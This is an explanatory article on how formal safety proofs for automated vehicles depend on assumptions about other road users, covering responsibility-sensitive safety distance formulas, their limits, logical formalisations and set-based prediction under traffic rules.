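# Assumptions about other road users in formally verified automated driving

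## What a proof of safe driving assumes about other people

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes with no human at the controls. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has some property in every case that a model of it covers. To apply it to driving, engineers write equations for how vehicles move and specify the automated vehicle's *driving policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions. They then try to prove that no collision, or no collision of a given kind, can result. The vehicle whose safety they want to prove is the *ego vehicle*. The proof requires assumptions about what *other road users* will do, meaning all the drivers, riders, pedestrians and other automated vehicles that the ego vehicle does not control.

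Test driving alone is a poor substitute for a proof because the events that matter most are so rare. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving and argues that society would want machines to do a thousand times better. To demonstrate that from road data, a company would have to drive some 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 170 million miles by December 2025. That is enough to support more modest claims. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road-safety institute IIHS, reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had. But that figure only describes traffic the cars have already met. The 2017 paper, written at the driver-assistance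 company Mobileye, instead proposes a formal model called *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), which sets safe distances and duties for each road user.

### Why someone can always hit the car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a proof cannot guarantee that the ego vehicle will never have an accident. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. Their example is an ego vehicle surrounded by other cars on a multi-lane road. If one of those cars swerves into the ego vehicle, it has nowhere to go, so no action available to it is absolutely safe. Designers cannot forbid the ego vehicle from getting into that position, which they say would amount to "staying in the parking lot", because any highway with more than two lanes will produce it sooner or later.

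*Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2024) points out that even a parked car is not strictly safe, because another driver can run into it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018), which uses quite different methods, likewise says that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is "neither meaningful nor possible".

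Other drivers sometimes hit automated cars that are standing still. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, all serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a light. One SUV driver cut in front of a Waymo, backed into it, pulled forward and backed into it again, and it is hard to think of a driving policy that would have prevented that.

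### The shape of a conditional guarantee

Engineers can prove a *conditional guarantee* that the ego vehicle is safe if certain premises hold. Some premises concern the present moment, for instance that the gap to the car ahead is large enough. Others, the *behavioural assumptions*, limit what other road users may do from now on. A model of motion connects the premises to the conclusion. It includes reaction times, braking rates and the differential equations that turn them into positions.

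*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) compresses such a guarantee into one line of logic:

$$[P]\;\alpha\;[Q] : S$$

Here $P$ is a condition that holds at the start, and $\alpha$ is a program that mixes control decisions with continuous motion. $Q$ holds when the program ends, such as a stop at the desired place, and $S$ holds throughout, such as the absence of a collision. In RSS, $P$ is a condition on distance and $\alpha$ is the *proper response*, which is what a road user must do once a distance becomes unsafe.

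The behavioural assumptions are easy to overlook in this notation because they can be written inside $\alpha$. In the programming notation used in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), for example, one instruction gives a variable, such as a moving obstacle's acceleration, any value. The next instruction is a test that discards every value above a bound. The proof then covers only the behaviour that passes the test, though that includes infinitely many cases.

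Suppose an ego vehicle follows another car in the same lane, both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to RSS for logicians, quotes a set of example limits. The ego vehicle responds within 0.3 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². Under these limits, the RSS distance rule requires a gap of about 34 metres, which provably lets the ego vehicle stop in time. If the front driver has good tyres and a dry road, and brakes at 10 m/s², the front car stops five metres shorter than the calculation allowed for. An ego vehicle that does only what the rule requires would then, in the worst case, hit the front car at a little over 20 km/h.

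The proof is correct, but the front driver did something that one of its premises excluded, so the theorem did not apply. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know exactly how hard the front car can brake, and that if the true figure exceeds the assumed one, "the inductive proof breaks". Every such proof excludes some events. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that strikes the front car and stops it instantly. Hardly anyone would object to excluding that, but excluding hard braking on a dry road is harder to justify, and no theorem can settle which events a proof should exclude. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

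AI safety researchers have described a general version of this construction, called *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In driving, the world model includes the assumptions about how other road users behave. The difficulty is that the proof guarantees safety only if they behave as assumed.

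### Three things a proof can conclude

Claims of "provable safety" differ a good deal in what comes after the "if".

A few proofs conclude that no collision happens. Mitsch and colleagues prove this for a broad class of robot controllers when the obstacles stand still. Once the obstacles move, the proof has to assume something about every road user. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no accidents, a result they call utopia, if all road users keep within the assumed limits and respond properly to danger. Hasuo considers that condition unrealistic on roads with human drivers.

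Most frameworks prove a narrower claim, that the ego vehicle *causes* no collision, and they define this more or less strictly. Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, define a moving robot as not at fault so long as it touches no obstacle, and a stationary robot as never at fault. To prove that their planner meets this definition, they need a prediction that contains every nearby obstacle at every moment of the planning period. They leave the method of obtaining that prediction to others. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines legal safety as the ego vehicle never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

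The weak point of the not-at-fault definition is its treatment of stationary robots. Vaskov and colleagues themselves note that a robot could satisfy the definition by never moving. It could also satisfy the definition after stopping somewhere dangerous. On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error put a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Understanding AI reports that four vehicles got round it before a Honda SUV, trying to do the same, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. The Waymo was stationary and nothing touched it, so it was not at fault under the 2019 definition.

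Mitsch and colleagues distinguish *passive safety*, which requires the robot to be at rest whenever a collision occurs, from *passive friendly safety*, which also requires it to leave others enough room to avoid the collision. The proof of passive safety needs only an upper limit on how fast obstacles move. The proof of passive friendly safety also needs a minimum for their braking power and a maximum for their reaction time, because the room they need depends on how quickly they can stop.

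The remaining kind of conclusion is a probability. *Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (2018) starts from a number $\theta$, the chance that another agent stays inside its predicted region for the length of the forecast. For a group of $N$ agents the paper derives the bound

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{collision}) \le 1 - \theta^{N}.$$

With $\theta = 0.99$ and ten agents, the right-hand side is nearly 10%, which is far too high for a street, so the predictions would have to be much more reliable for the bound to be useful in practice. Multiplying the $\theta$s together is also right only if the predictions fail independently, and on a road they may well fail together, for example when it starts to rain or when drivers in a city pick up a new habit. Like an absolute conclusion, a probabilistic one rests on a behavioural assumption, in this case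 about how often people do what the model predicts.

### Too cautious to move, or too trusting to be right

Assuming less about other road users reduces the risk of a false premise, but a car that must allow for anything physics permits would have to drive too cautiously for normal traffic. In the two-car example, if the front car may stop instantly, the ego vehicle must treat it as a stationary obstacle, and the required gap grows from 34 metres to 59. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this extreme does not allow a normal flow of traffic. Similarly, if the ego vehicle may change lanes only into a gap so long that nobody else has to adjust, it will block the road while it waits for one. Human drivers do not plan for the worst case. The law requires them to take reasonable care, and they make reasonable assumptions about one another.

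Roboticists call the extreme outcome the *freezing robot problem*. When the surroundings become complicated enough, the planner finds every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the trouble begins well before a full stop, for example when an automated car creeps across an intersection. It cites one experiment in which a robot's performance had already fallen threefold at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while another found that robots froze only at 0.55. An early Google car had this problem in 2009. According to The Week, which quotes the *New York Times*, it could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the human drivers to halt completely and they kept inching forward.

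A car that never moves satisfies many safety theorems, so a safety theorem alone is poor evidence that a vehicle is useful. Some researchers therefore also prove that the vehicle can make progress. Mitsch and colleagues, for example, show that their robot can still reach its waypoints and get through intersections under stated conditions.

It is also not always safer to err on the side of caution. Understanding AI found that the mistakes Waymo's cars made were almost always overly cautious ones, such as stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Waymo product manager Chris Ludwick says that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that the company needed "confidently assertive" ones to expand in San Francisco.

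The designers have to limit what the car assumes other road users might do, tightly enough that it can make progress but loosely enough that people mostly stay within the limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would have regulators set the numbers, because setting them means deciding what one driver may expect of another. That seems right, but it assumes people will behave roughly the same way on the road after automated cars arrive.

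### The driver who goes first

People may change how they act because automated vehicles are present or drive in a certain way, which is called *behavioural adaptation*. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a TikTok video in which Riley Rojas says that she likes meeting a Waymo at a stop sign, and that she goes first even when it is not her turn because she knows the car will stop. One video doesn't show how many drivers do the same, and Rojas may be exaggerating for her audience. But her reasoning is sensible and requires only some experience of how the cars behave.

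Suppose an engineer had watched that intersection before the Waymos came, found that drivers nearly always took their turn, and made this a premise of a safety proof. The premise would have been true then, but the ego vehicle's own caution later made it false, at least for Rojas. Better data from before the cars arrived might have revealed how hard drivers can brake, since hard-braking drivers were already on the road, but it could not have revealed Rojas's habit, which developed in response to the cars.

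The same thing can happen in reverse when the company changes the driving policy. Bindley spoke to Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco pedestrian who had just stepped clear of the front of a waiting Waymo in a crosswalk when it began to accelerate. This surprised him because he was used to the older cars, which waited longer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised a similar objection to testing by simulation in 2017. They argued that a simulator may reproduce traffic accurately around one driving policy but not another, because the new policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way that nobody modelled. The argument also applies to a behavioural assumption whose numbers came from traffic around the old policy.

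## Bounding how others brake and steer: responsibility-sensitive safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build RSS on five rules of ordinary good driving:

1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, never as something you take.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

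The rules are an interpretation of the *duty of care*, the tort-law principle that people must take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. "Reasonable" is too vague for a proof, so the paper translates the rules into distances, accelerations and response times. Many of these numbers limit what the ego vehicle may do and also set what it may expect of other road users.

### The safe following distance

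The simplest case is a single lane in which the ego vehicle follows another car. The model allows for the worst on both sides. For a response time $\rho$ the ego vehicle has not yet reacted and may even be accelerating, at up to $a_{acc}$. After that it brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder. The front car meanwhile brakes at up to $b_{max}$. If the ego vehicle travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

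$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{acc})^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right)$$

The positive terms add up to the ego vehicle's stopping distance, and the last term subtracts the front car's. If the front car is much faster, the result is negative and any gap is sufficient.

Suppose again that both cars travel at 20 m/s, but the ego vehicle now responds more slowly and has better brakes, with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a_{acc}$ = 2 m/s², $b_{min}$ = 6 m/s² and $b_{max}$ = 8 m/s².

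| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r\rho$ | distance at the original speed during the response time | 10.00 m |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2$ | extra distance from accelerating in that time | 0.25 m |
| $(v_r+\rho\, a_{acc})^2/2b_{min}$ | ego vehicle's braking distance from 21 m/s | 36.75 m |
| $-v_f^2/2b_{max}$ | front car's braking distance | −25.00 m |
| $d$ | required gap | 22.00 m |

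Three of the four limits describe the ego vehicle, so its maker can measure them and correct for changes. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) does this for a car that hands some of its computing to a remote server. The wireless link lengthens the response time $\rho$, and in the running example every extra tenth of a second adds about 2.8 metres to the required gap. The car therefore uses the server only while the gap is long enough for the slower response, and prepares to switch back to its own computer when the gap gets shorter.

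The remaining limit, $b_{max}$, is a behavioural assumption, and it takes 25 metres off the required gap.

If the front driver brakes at 10 m/s² when the gap is exactly 22 metres, the front car stops after 20 metres instead of 25. That leaves the ego vehicle 42 metres of road when it needs 47 to stop. Two seconds after the front driver starts braking, the front car has stopped and the ego vehicle is 7 metres behind it, still doing 12 m/s. It hits the front car at about 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h. Even if the ego vehicle had held a steady speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it would have hit the front car at 4 m/s.

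### Where the proof relies on the other driver

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping points, so a proof must also show that the cars cannot collide earlier, while both are still moving. Hasuo considers each way the two speeds can compare over time and shows that the gap is always smallest either at the start or when the ego vehicle stops. The argument works only if $b_{min}$ is smaller than $b_{max}$. If the ego vehicle braked harder than the maximum assumed for the front car, the gap might be smallest partway through, and the formula could then give too short a distance. This condition is worth checking in practice because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher $b_{min}$ for robotic cars than for human drivers.

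That covers one episode of braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to a whole journey by induction. They divide the journey into stretches and show that each one starts with a safe gap and contains no collision. Italics in the steps below mark the premises about other road users.

1. The ego vehicle stands still until it first drives off, and it may drive off only if the gap is safe. While it stands it hits nobody from behind. *The front car does not reverse into it.*
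2. Suppose a stretch starts with a safe gap. If the gap stays safe for ever there is no collision, since two cars cannot touch without first being too close. *No third vehicle drops into the gap*, which is true here only because the model has a single lane.
3. Otherwise there is a first moment at which the gap becomes unsafe. The ego vehicle now makes its proper response: it accelerates at no more than $a_{acc}$ for the response time, then brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of a safe gap, it does not hit the front car in this time. *The front car brakes at no more than $b_{max}$ and does not reverse.*
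4. If the gap is safe again, a new stretch begins. If the ego vehicle has stopped, it has to wait until the gap is safe, and the new stretch begins when it drives off. *The front car does not reverse while it waits.*

The number $b_{max}$ appears only in step 3, but every later stretch depends on that step.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this case with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer control with continuous motion, in which they had to write down every premise. Their model discards any run in which the front car brakes harder than $b_{max}$, and it keeps both speeds from going below zero. The proof relies on the fact that the point where the ego vehicle could stop always lies behind the point where the front car could stop.

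The distance is also provably minimal. If the gap is any shorter, some behaviour within the limits ends in a collision. A company that wants its cars to follow more closely therefore has to give them better brakes or a faster response, or assume more about the driver in front.

RSS also turns the assumption about the front driver into a duty not to brake harder than $b_{max}$ while the gap is unsafe. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) explains the limit as a way to leave following vehicles enough time and space to react. In the running example, the gap becomes unsafe as soon as the front driver brakes, so a driver who brakes at 10 m/s², perhaps because a child has run into the road, breaks the rule. RSS holds road users responsible for an accident if they did not make the proper response, so the driver who braked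 for the child would, oddly, be responsible for being hit from behind, and the ego vehicle would not.

### Side by side and head-on

RSS treats sideways movement in much the same way. No car keeps its sideways speed at exactly zero, so the model ignores wobbles smaller than a margin $\mu$. A sideways gap is safe if both cars could accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways until neither is drifting, and still end up at least $\mu$ apart. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the speeds at which the cars are moving towards each other, and $u_i' = u_i + \rho\, a_{lat}$ for those speeds at the end of the response time. The smallest safe gap is then

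$$d_{lat} = \mu + \max\left(0,\; \sum_{i=1,2}\left[\frac{u_i+u_i'}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u_i'^2}{2b_{lat}}\right]\right)$$

With a response time of 0.5 s and illustrative values of 0.2 m/s² for the sideways acceleration limit and 0.8 m/s² for sideways braking, two cars that both drive straight need a sideways gap of about 6 centimetres plus $\mu$. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need about 53 centimetres plus $\mu$.

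Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS calls a situation dangerous only when both gaps are unsafe. The required response depends on which gap became unsafe last. A car that comes up too fast behind another must brake. Cars that were already side by side must stop moving towards each other, so a driver who cuts in at a short gap is the one who must stop moving sideways.

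The proof assumes more of other drivers for sideways motion than it does in a single lane. A front driver only has to avoid braking too hard, but a driver who drifts sideways has to notice the danger and correct it within the response time. If the ego vehicle is already driving straight, it has nothing to correct, and under the basic rule its safety depends on the other driver. The sideways rule also has less support from formal verification. Strauss and Mitsch left it for future work because a car can change its sideways direction without stopping in between and their lengthwise proof does not carry over easily.

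When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, both must brake, and under RSS the one on the wrong side is expected to brake harder. If both brake at 6 m/s² and the other limits stay as in the running example, they need 94 metres between them. Half of that is the stopping distance of the oncoming driver, who has to react within half a second. Strauss and Mitsch also proved this case, with equal braking for both cars.

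### Crossing routes

Where two routes cross, "ahead" and "behind" don't have their ordinary meaning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider two cars safely apart if any of three conditions holds: the car without priority can still stop before it reaches the other's route, one car is clearly ahead and the other can stop behind it, or the two cannot reach the same spot at the same time.

If a car has run out of room and is stuck in the junction, a driver with a green light and enough distance must brake for it. This is what "right of way is given, not taken" means. Until something like that happens, the ego vehicle may rely on other drivers to yield. Even if a driver on the side road could have stopped and does not, the basic proper response still lets the car with priority drive on normally. Only the fifth rule, about avoiding accidents, obliges it to react.

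Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, studied a harder case in which the ego vehicle turns across the path of an oncoming car while both have a green light. They asked when it is safe for the ego vehicle to respond to danger by stopping as fast as it can. In their model, the oncoming driver may accelerate, cruise or brake at will until the ego vehicle enters the area where the two lanes overlap, and must then brake after a fixed response time. An algorithm worked backwards from collisions to derive a condition on the two cars' positions and speeds that rules out a collision.

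The team then simulated 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each with eight versions of the oncoming driver. None of the 2,296 combinations that met the condition led to a collision. Of the 620 that did not meet it, 558 led to a collision with at least one version of the driver, so the condition is at most slightly stricter than necessary.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm works, but they do not test the assumption about the oncoming driver. The team programmed every simulated driver to brake on seeing the ego vehicle in the way. The response time was 0.3 seconds, which is fast for a person who does not expect a car to turn across the road.

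Haydon and colleagues also show why a rule proved for one situation should not be used in another. They cite tests in which a simulated car protected by an existing RSS software library drove dangerously at an intersection because the library was in effect applying the rule for following a car in a lane.

### Pedestrians and hidden areas

For pedestrians, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep the same structure and change the numbers. A person standing in a residential street might set off in any direction, so the model calculates how far the person could get along a straight line in every direction. With a response time of half a second and a limit of 2 m/s² on both speeding up and slowing down, that distance is 50 centimetres. The ego vehicle has to be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the person.

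The distance is only 50 centimetres because the calculation assumes the pedestrian notices the car after half a second and stops. Someone who sets off at the same 2 m/s² without looking would cover 4 metres in two seconds. The assumption about attention therefore matters much more here than the one about acceleration.

The paper's other example is a person running down the street at 10 km/h. Cars should not enter the runner's path within about 15 metres of them. If a car enters at a greater distance and the runner fails to stop, the runner is responsible. The 15-metre figure is puzzling, since the calculation used for the standing pedestrian gives only about 5 metres at this speed. Anyone using the example should recalculate the distance.

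On a road where cars have priority, the ego vehicle may assume that people on the pavement will stay there, so it can pass someone waiting at a red pedestrian light without slowing down. If that person steps out while the ego vehicle can still stop, it must stop. If it is too late to stop, the ego vehicle is not responsible.

Hidden areas need further assumptions. Suppose the ego vehicle has to pull out past a building that blocks its view. However slowly it goes, a car just out of sight could be approaching fast enough to make the move unsafe. If the ego vehicle had to allow for every possible speed, it could never pull out. RSS therefore limits how fast a hidden road user may have been going before the ego vehicle could first see it, with a higher limit on the road that has priority. The ego vehicle must be careful enough for anyone within those limits, and it may treat anything faster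 as unreasonable. By the same reasoning, it may assume that a child behind a parked car will not dash out in front of it, even though many people would want it to allow for that possibility.

On a motorway, the car in front may hide a danger just beyond it. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 45 metres to stop if it brakes at 10 m/s², and drivers often follow one another more closely than that. They rely on the front car to slow down if something is in the way. RSS likewise lets the ego vehicle assume that the front car is responding properly to whatever is ahead of it.

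The front driver may instead swerve around a stationary car at the last moment, leaving the ego vehicle no time to stop. If the ego vehicle cannot swerve as well, it hits the stationary car without having broken any rule. The front driver broke a rule but did not hit anyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear who is responsible.

### When someone else has made a mistake

The fifth rule adds that if another road user fails to make a proper response, the ego vehicle must still try to avoid the accident. It looks for an *evasive manoeuvre*, a plan of braking, steering or both that avoids the collision and ends with the cars safely apart. The plan must respect the ego vehicle's duties to everyone else from the start and stay within the general limits on braking and steering.

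In the running example, this rule can prevent the crash. When the front driver brakes at 10 m/s², the ego vehicle can calculate that its minimum braking of 6 m/s² will not be enough. If it brakes at 7.5 m/s² after the same half-second, it stops a little over two metres behind the front vehicle. Because 7.5 m/s² is below the limit of 8 m/s², whoever is following the ego vehicle already had to allow for braking that hard.

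To plan the manoeuvre, the ego vehicle has to predict what the offending driver will do next. RSS uses what the paper calls a naive prediction, which assumes that the other road user keeps its current acceleration and, if it is slowing down, remains stationary once it has stopped. This is reasonable for a driver making an emergency stop, but much less so for one who is drifting across a lane and may suddenly notice and brake or steer back. The theory does not guarantee that the manoeuvre will work in such a case, or even that one exists. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show only that, with this extra duty added, their result still holds for traffic in which everyone follows the rules.

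### No accidents and no blame

The paper's strongest result is that no collisions occur if everyone complies, and it holds even with hidden areas. The swerving driver in the motorway example must have broken a rule to get so close to the stationary car, so the situation never arises in fully compliant traffic.

A manufacturer wants a different theorem, namely that a car which follows the rules is never to blame. This theorem requires no assumption about how other people drive, but it is nearly true by definition, because RSS defines the responsible party as whoever failed to comply. It still has some content, because if two road users who can see each other collide, at least one of them must have broken a rule and is therefore responsible.

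The ego vehicle can also always obey the rules. It works out its duties towards each other road user separately, derives a limit on its own acceleration from each, and keeps to the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to design the rules carefully so that these duties would not conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached too fast from behind, for example, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

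A single careless driver makes the premise of the no-accident theorem false, and the theorem then guarantees nothing, even for two careful drivers further down the road. The no-blame theorem stays true however badly other people drive, so it does not indicate how often they will hit the ego vehicle. The single-lane result is more informative than either theorem. It shows that a compliant ego vehicle does not hit the car ahead as long as that car's driver does not brake too hard or reverse, and engineers can measure how often drivers do so.

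Haydon and colleagues think it realistic to assume that everyone complies with the RSS rules. They point out that the rules suit contracts and standards, that a safety system can enforce them inside a vehicle, and that the rules for pedestrians are mild, such as not jumping onto a highway. This is persuasive for automated vehicles, but a car driven by a person usually has no system that keeps it to RSS distances, and the proof of the intersection rule depends on that person braking in time.

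Researchers also disagree about what RSS can establish after a crash. Hasuo says it identifies the liable party as the one who did not respect its principles, which could help manufacturers who do not know how much liability they face. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* objects that RSS does not model responsibility in the philosophical sense and so cannot assign it for past events. The objection seems right about causes. RSS can show that somebody broke one of its rules, but not whether this caused the accident, and courts may care about both.

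### What the logicians found

The five rules are short and informal, and several groups have tried to write them in formal logic. These attempts have revealed duties that are easy to miss in the original wording.

Hasuo distinguishes two uses of the rules. A safety proof assumes that other road users follow them. The ego vehicle must also follow them so that others can rely on it, and this needs a separate proof. Hasuo can prove safety rigorously for a car in a lane, but argues only informally that the car acts responsibly, because nobody has defined the principles exactly enough. Hasuo also identifies an assumption that belongs to none of the five rules, namely that freak events such as the comet do not occur, and justifies it by arguing that nobody would hold the ego vehicle responsible in such a case.

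Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and had the most trouble with right of way. They began with a natural reading, that each car ought to make sure that it does not proceed unless everyone else has given way. But if a car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, it can meet this obligation only by making everyone else give way, so it follows in the logic that it ought to do so. They replaced this obligation with a more modest duty, that a car does not go if it has not been given right of way.

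The modest version does not require anyone to give way, and traffic would come to a standstill if nobody ever did. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a duty to let somebody through, but it falls on road users as a group, not on any single car. An engineer cannot program this duty into one car without assuming something about how the others will do their share.

They also object that RSS has a car check its duties towards every other road user separately. A car that keeps braking for no reason may make the driver behind it brake repeatedly too, until a third driver runs into the second. The first car has kept a proper distance from everyone, so it is not at fault under RSS, even though it helped cause the accident and could have avoided doing so. In their logic, permitting this amounts to permitting the car to facilitate accidents between others.

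The third driver must have been following too closely, since otherwise braking within the RSS limits could not have led to a crash. But on a road where many people do not keep the required distance, an automated car could comply with RSS and still cause a good deal of harm. RSS could give each car duties about the traffic as a whole, but it would then lose the separate checks that make its rules quick to compute and free of contradictions.

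Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the rules on limited visibility and avoiding accidents, which they considered too vague to formalise. That criticism is fair for the one-line versions, but the 2017 paper defines both rules in detail.

Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) modelled a longer task in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*. Their ego vehicle has to change lanes among three other vehicles and stop at a set place on the shoulder. A complex controller, possibly based on machine learning, normally drives the car, and a simple one takes over when the safety condition is about to fail. They wrote the model in Event-B, a language in which engineers start from a rough description and prove that each more detailed version is consistent with the one before. The software could not complete the proofs automatically, so they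 worked through all of them by hand.

The model explicitly lists conditions on the surroundings, including that the other vehicles drive at constant speed. The proof uses this condition directly to show that the ego vehicle keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while moving out of that vehicle's lane onto the shoulder. The simple controller does not accelerate and the vehicle ahead does not slow down, so the gap between them can only grow.

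This is a much stronger assumption than a limit on braking. In the original RSS proof, the front car may brake at any rate up to $b_{max}$, while this theorem doesn't cover even gentle braking. Kobayashi and colleagues were testing a modelling method, so it was sensible to start with a simple environment. But their model still uses a version of the RSS distance formula, which includes a term for the front car's emergency braking, so a reader who saw only the formula would think the proof covered a front car that brakes.

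## Predicting every lawful movement: reachable sets with traffic rules

RSS has a separate rule for each kind of encounter, and a rule proved for one kind can be dangerous in another. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich use the same calculation for every kind. They compute a *reachable set* for every other road user, which contains all the states (position, speed and heading) that the road user could be in at a given time under stated limits on its motion. They call this *set-based prediction*, and the ego vehicle must stay clear of all the predicted sets. The limits come partly from physics and partly from traffic law, so the main behavioural assumption is that other people drive, ride and walk legally.

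Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, a doctoral thesis from the group, explains why predictions can't rely on physics alone. Any oncoming car could physically swerve across the centre line, so an ego vehicle that allowed for this could never pass one on a two-lane road. But if it predicted only the most likely movements, it might hit someone who did something unlikely. Traffic law sets a limit between these extremes. The ego vehicle has to expect emergency braking and abrupt lane changes, which are legal, but not a car doing 120 km/h in a town.

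### From a moving point to a set

The simplest model treats a car as a point that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit $a_{max}$. Koschi and Altho​ff, in *SPOT*, a paper that introduced the group's open-source prediction tool, give the result. After a time $t$ the point lies somewhere in a circle. The centre of the circle has moved on at the car's original velocity, and its radius is

$$r(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}a_{max}t^2$$

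With a limit of 8 m/s², the radius is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three. A real car cannot reach every point in the circle, since it cannot move sideways freely. The proof is still valid because the set may include points the car cannot reach, as long as it includes every point the car can reach. Such a set is called an *over-approximation*. The software then adds the car's length and width. It also computes each set for a whole interval of time instead of a single instant, so that it does not miss a collision between two checks.

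The circle is far too big to be useful on a road, so the researchers combine it with other simple models, such as one that limits only movement along the lane. Each model includes everything a law-abiding car could do, so the region where they overlap does too.

Consider a car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) that can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 4 m/s². The second figure is lower because engine power is limited. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, let the acceleration limit fall as speed rises, and their default values give exactly 4 m/s² at this speed. In the next two seconds the car covers:

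- at least 12.25 metres, if it brakes fully and stops after 1.75 seconds;
- at most 28 + 8 = 36 metres, if it accelerates throughout;
- at most 7.5 + 24 = 31.5 metres, if it may not exceed 16 m/s, a speed it reaches after half a second.

The speed cap removes 4.5 metres, about the length of a car, from the far end of the set. If the ego vehicle uses that space, its safety depends on the other driver keeping to the cap. A rule against reversing removes 25 centimetres from the near end. Without that rule, the circle begins at 12 metres, because a point that kept accelerating backwards after stopping would roll back that distance.

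### The rules for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians

The rules come from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which underlies traffic law in 78 countries. The 2020 version has the following default limits.

| | Motor vehicles | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and braking | up to 8 m/s² | up to 3.5 m/s² | up to 1 m/s² |
| Speed | up to 1.2 times the speed limit | up to 12 m/s | up to 2 m/s |
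| Place | on the road, in lanes that run their way | on the road or cycle lanes, in lanes that run their way | on pavements and crossings, with exceptions |
| Direction | no reversing, no turning round within a lane | same as motor vehicles | any |
| Duties to others | give way; leave the ego vehicle a safe distance | same as motor vehicles | cross only with priority |

The factor of 1.2 allows for the many drivers who speed a little. Users of the software can change it and every other number in the table.

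Pedestrians need exceptions because they often step into the road where they shouldn't. In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues enlarge the set in stages. They assume that someone on the pavement will stay there or use a crossing. If a person is walking towards the road too fast to stop at the kerb, the set includes the part of the road needed for stopping. If the person can no longer stop within that area, the set includes a two-metre-wide corridor straight across the road. For someone walking along the edge of the road, it includes a one-metre-wide strip.

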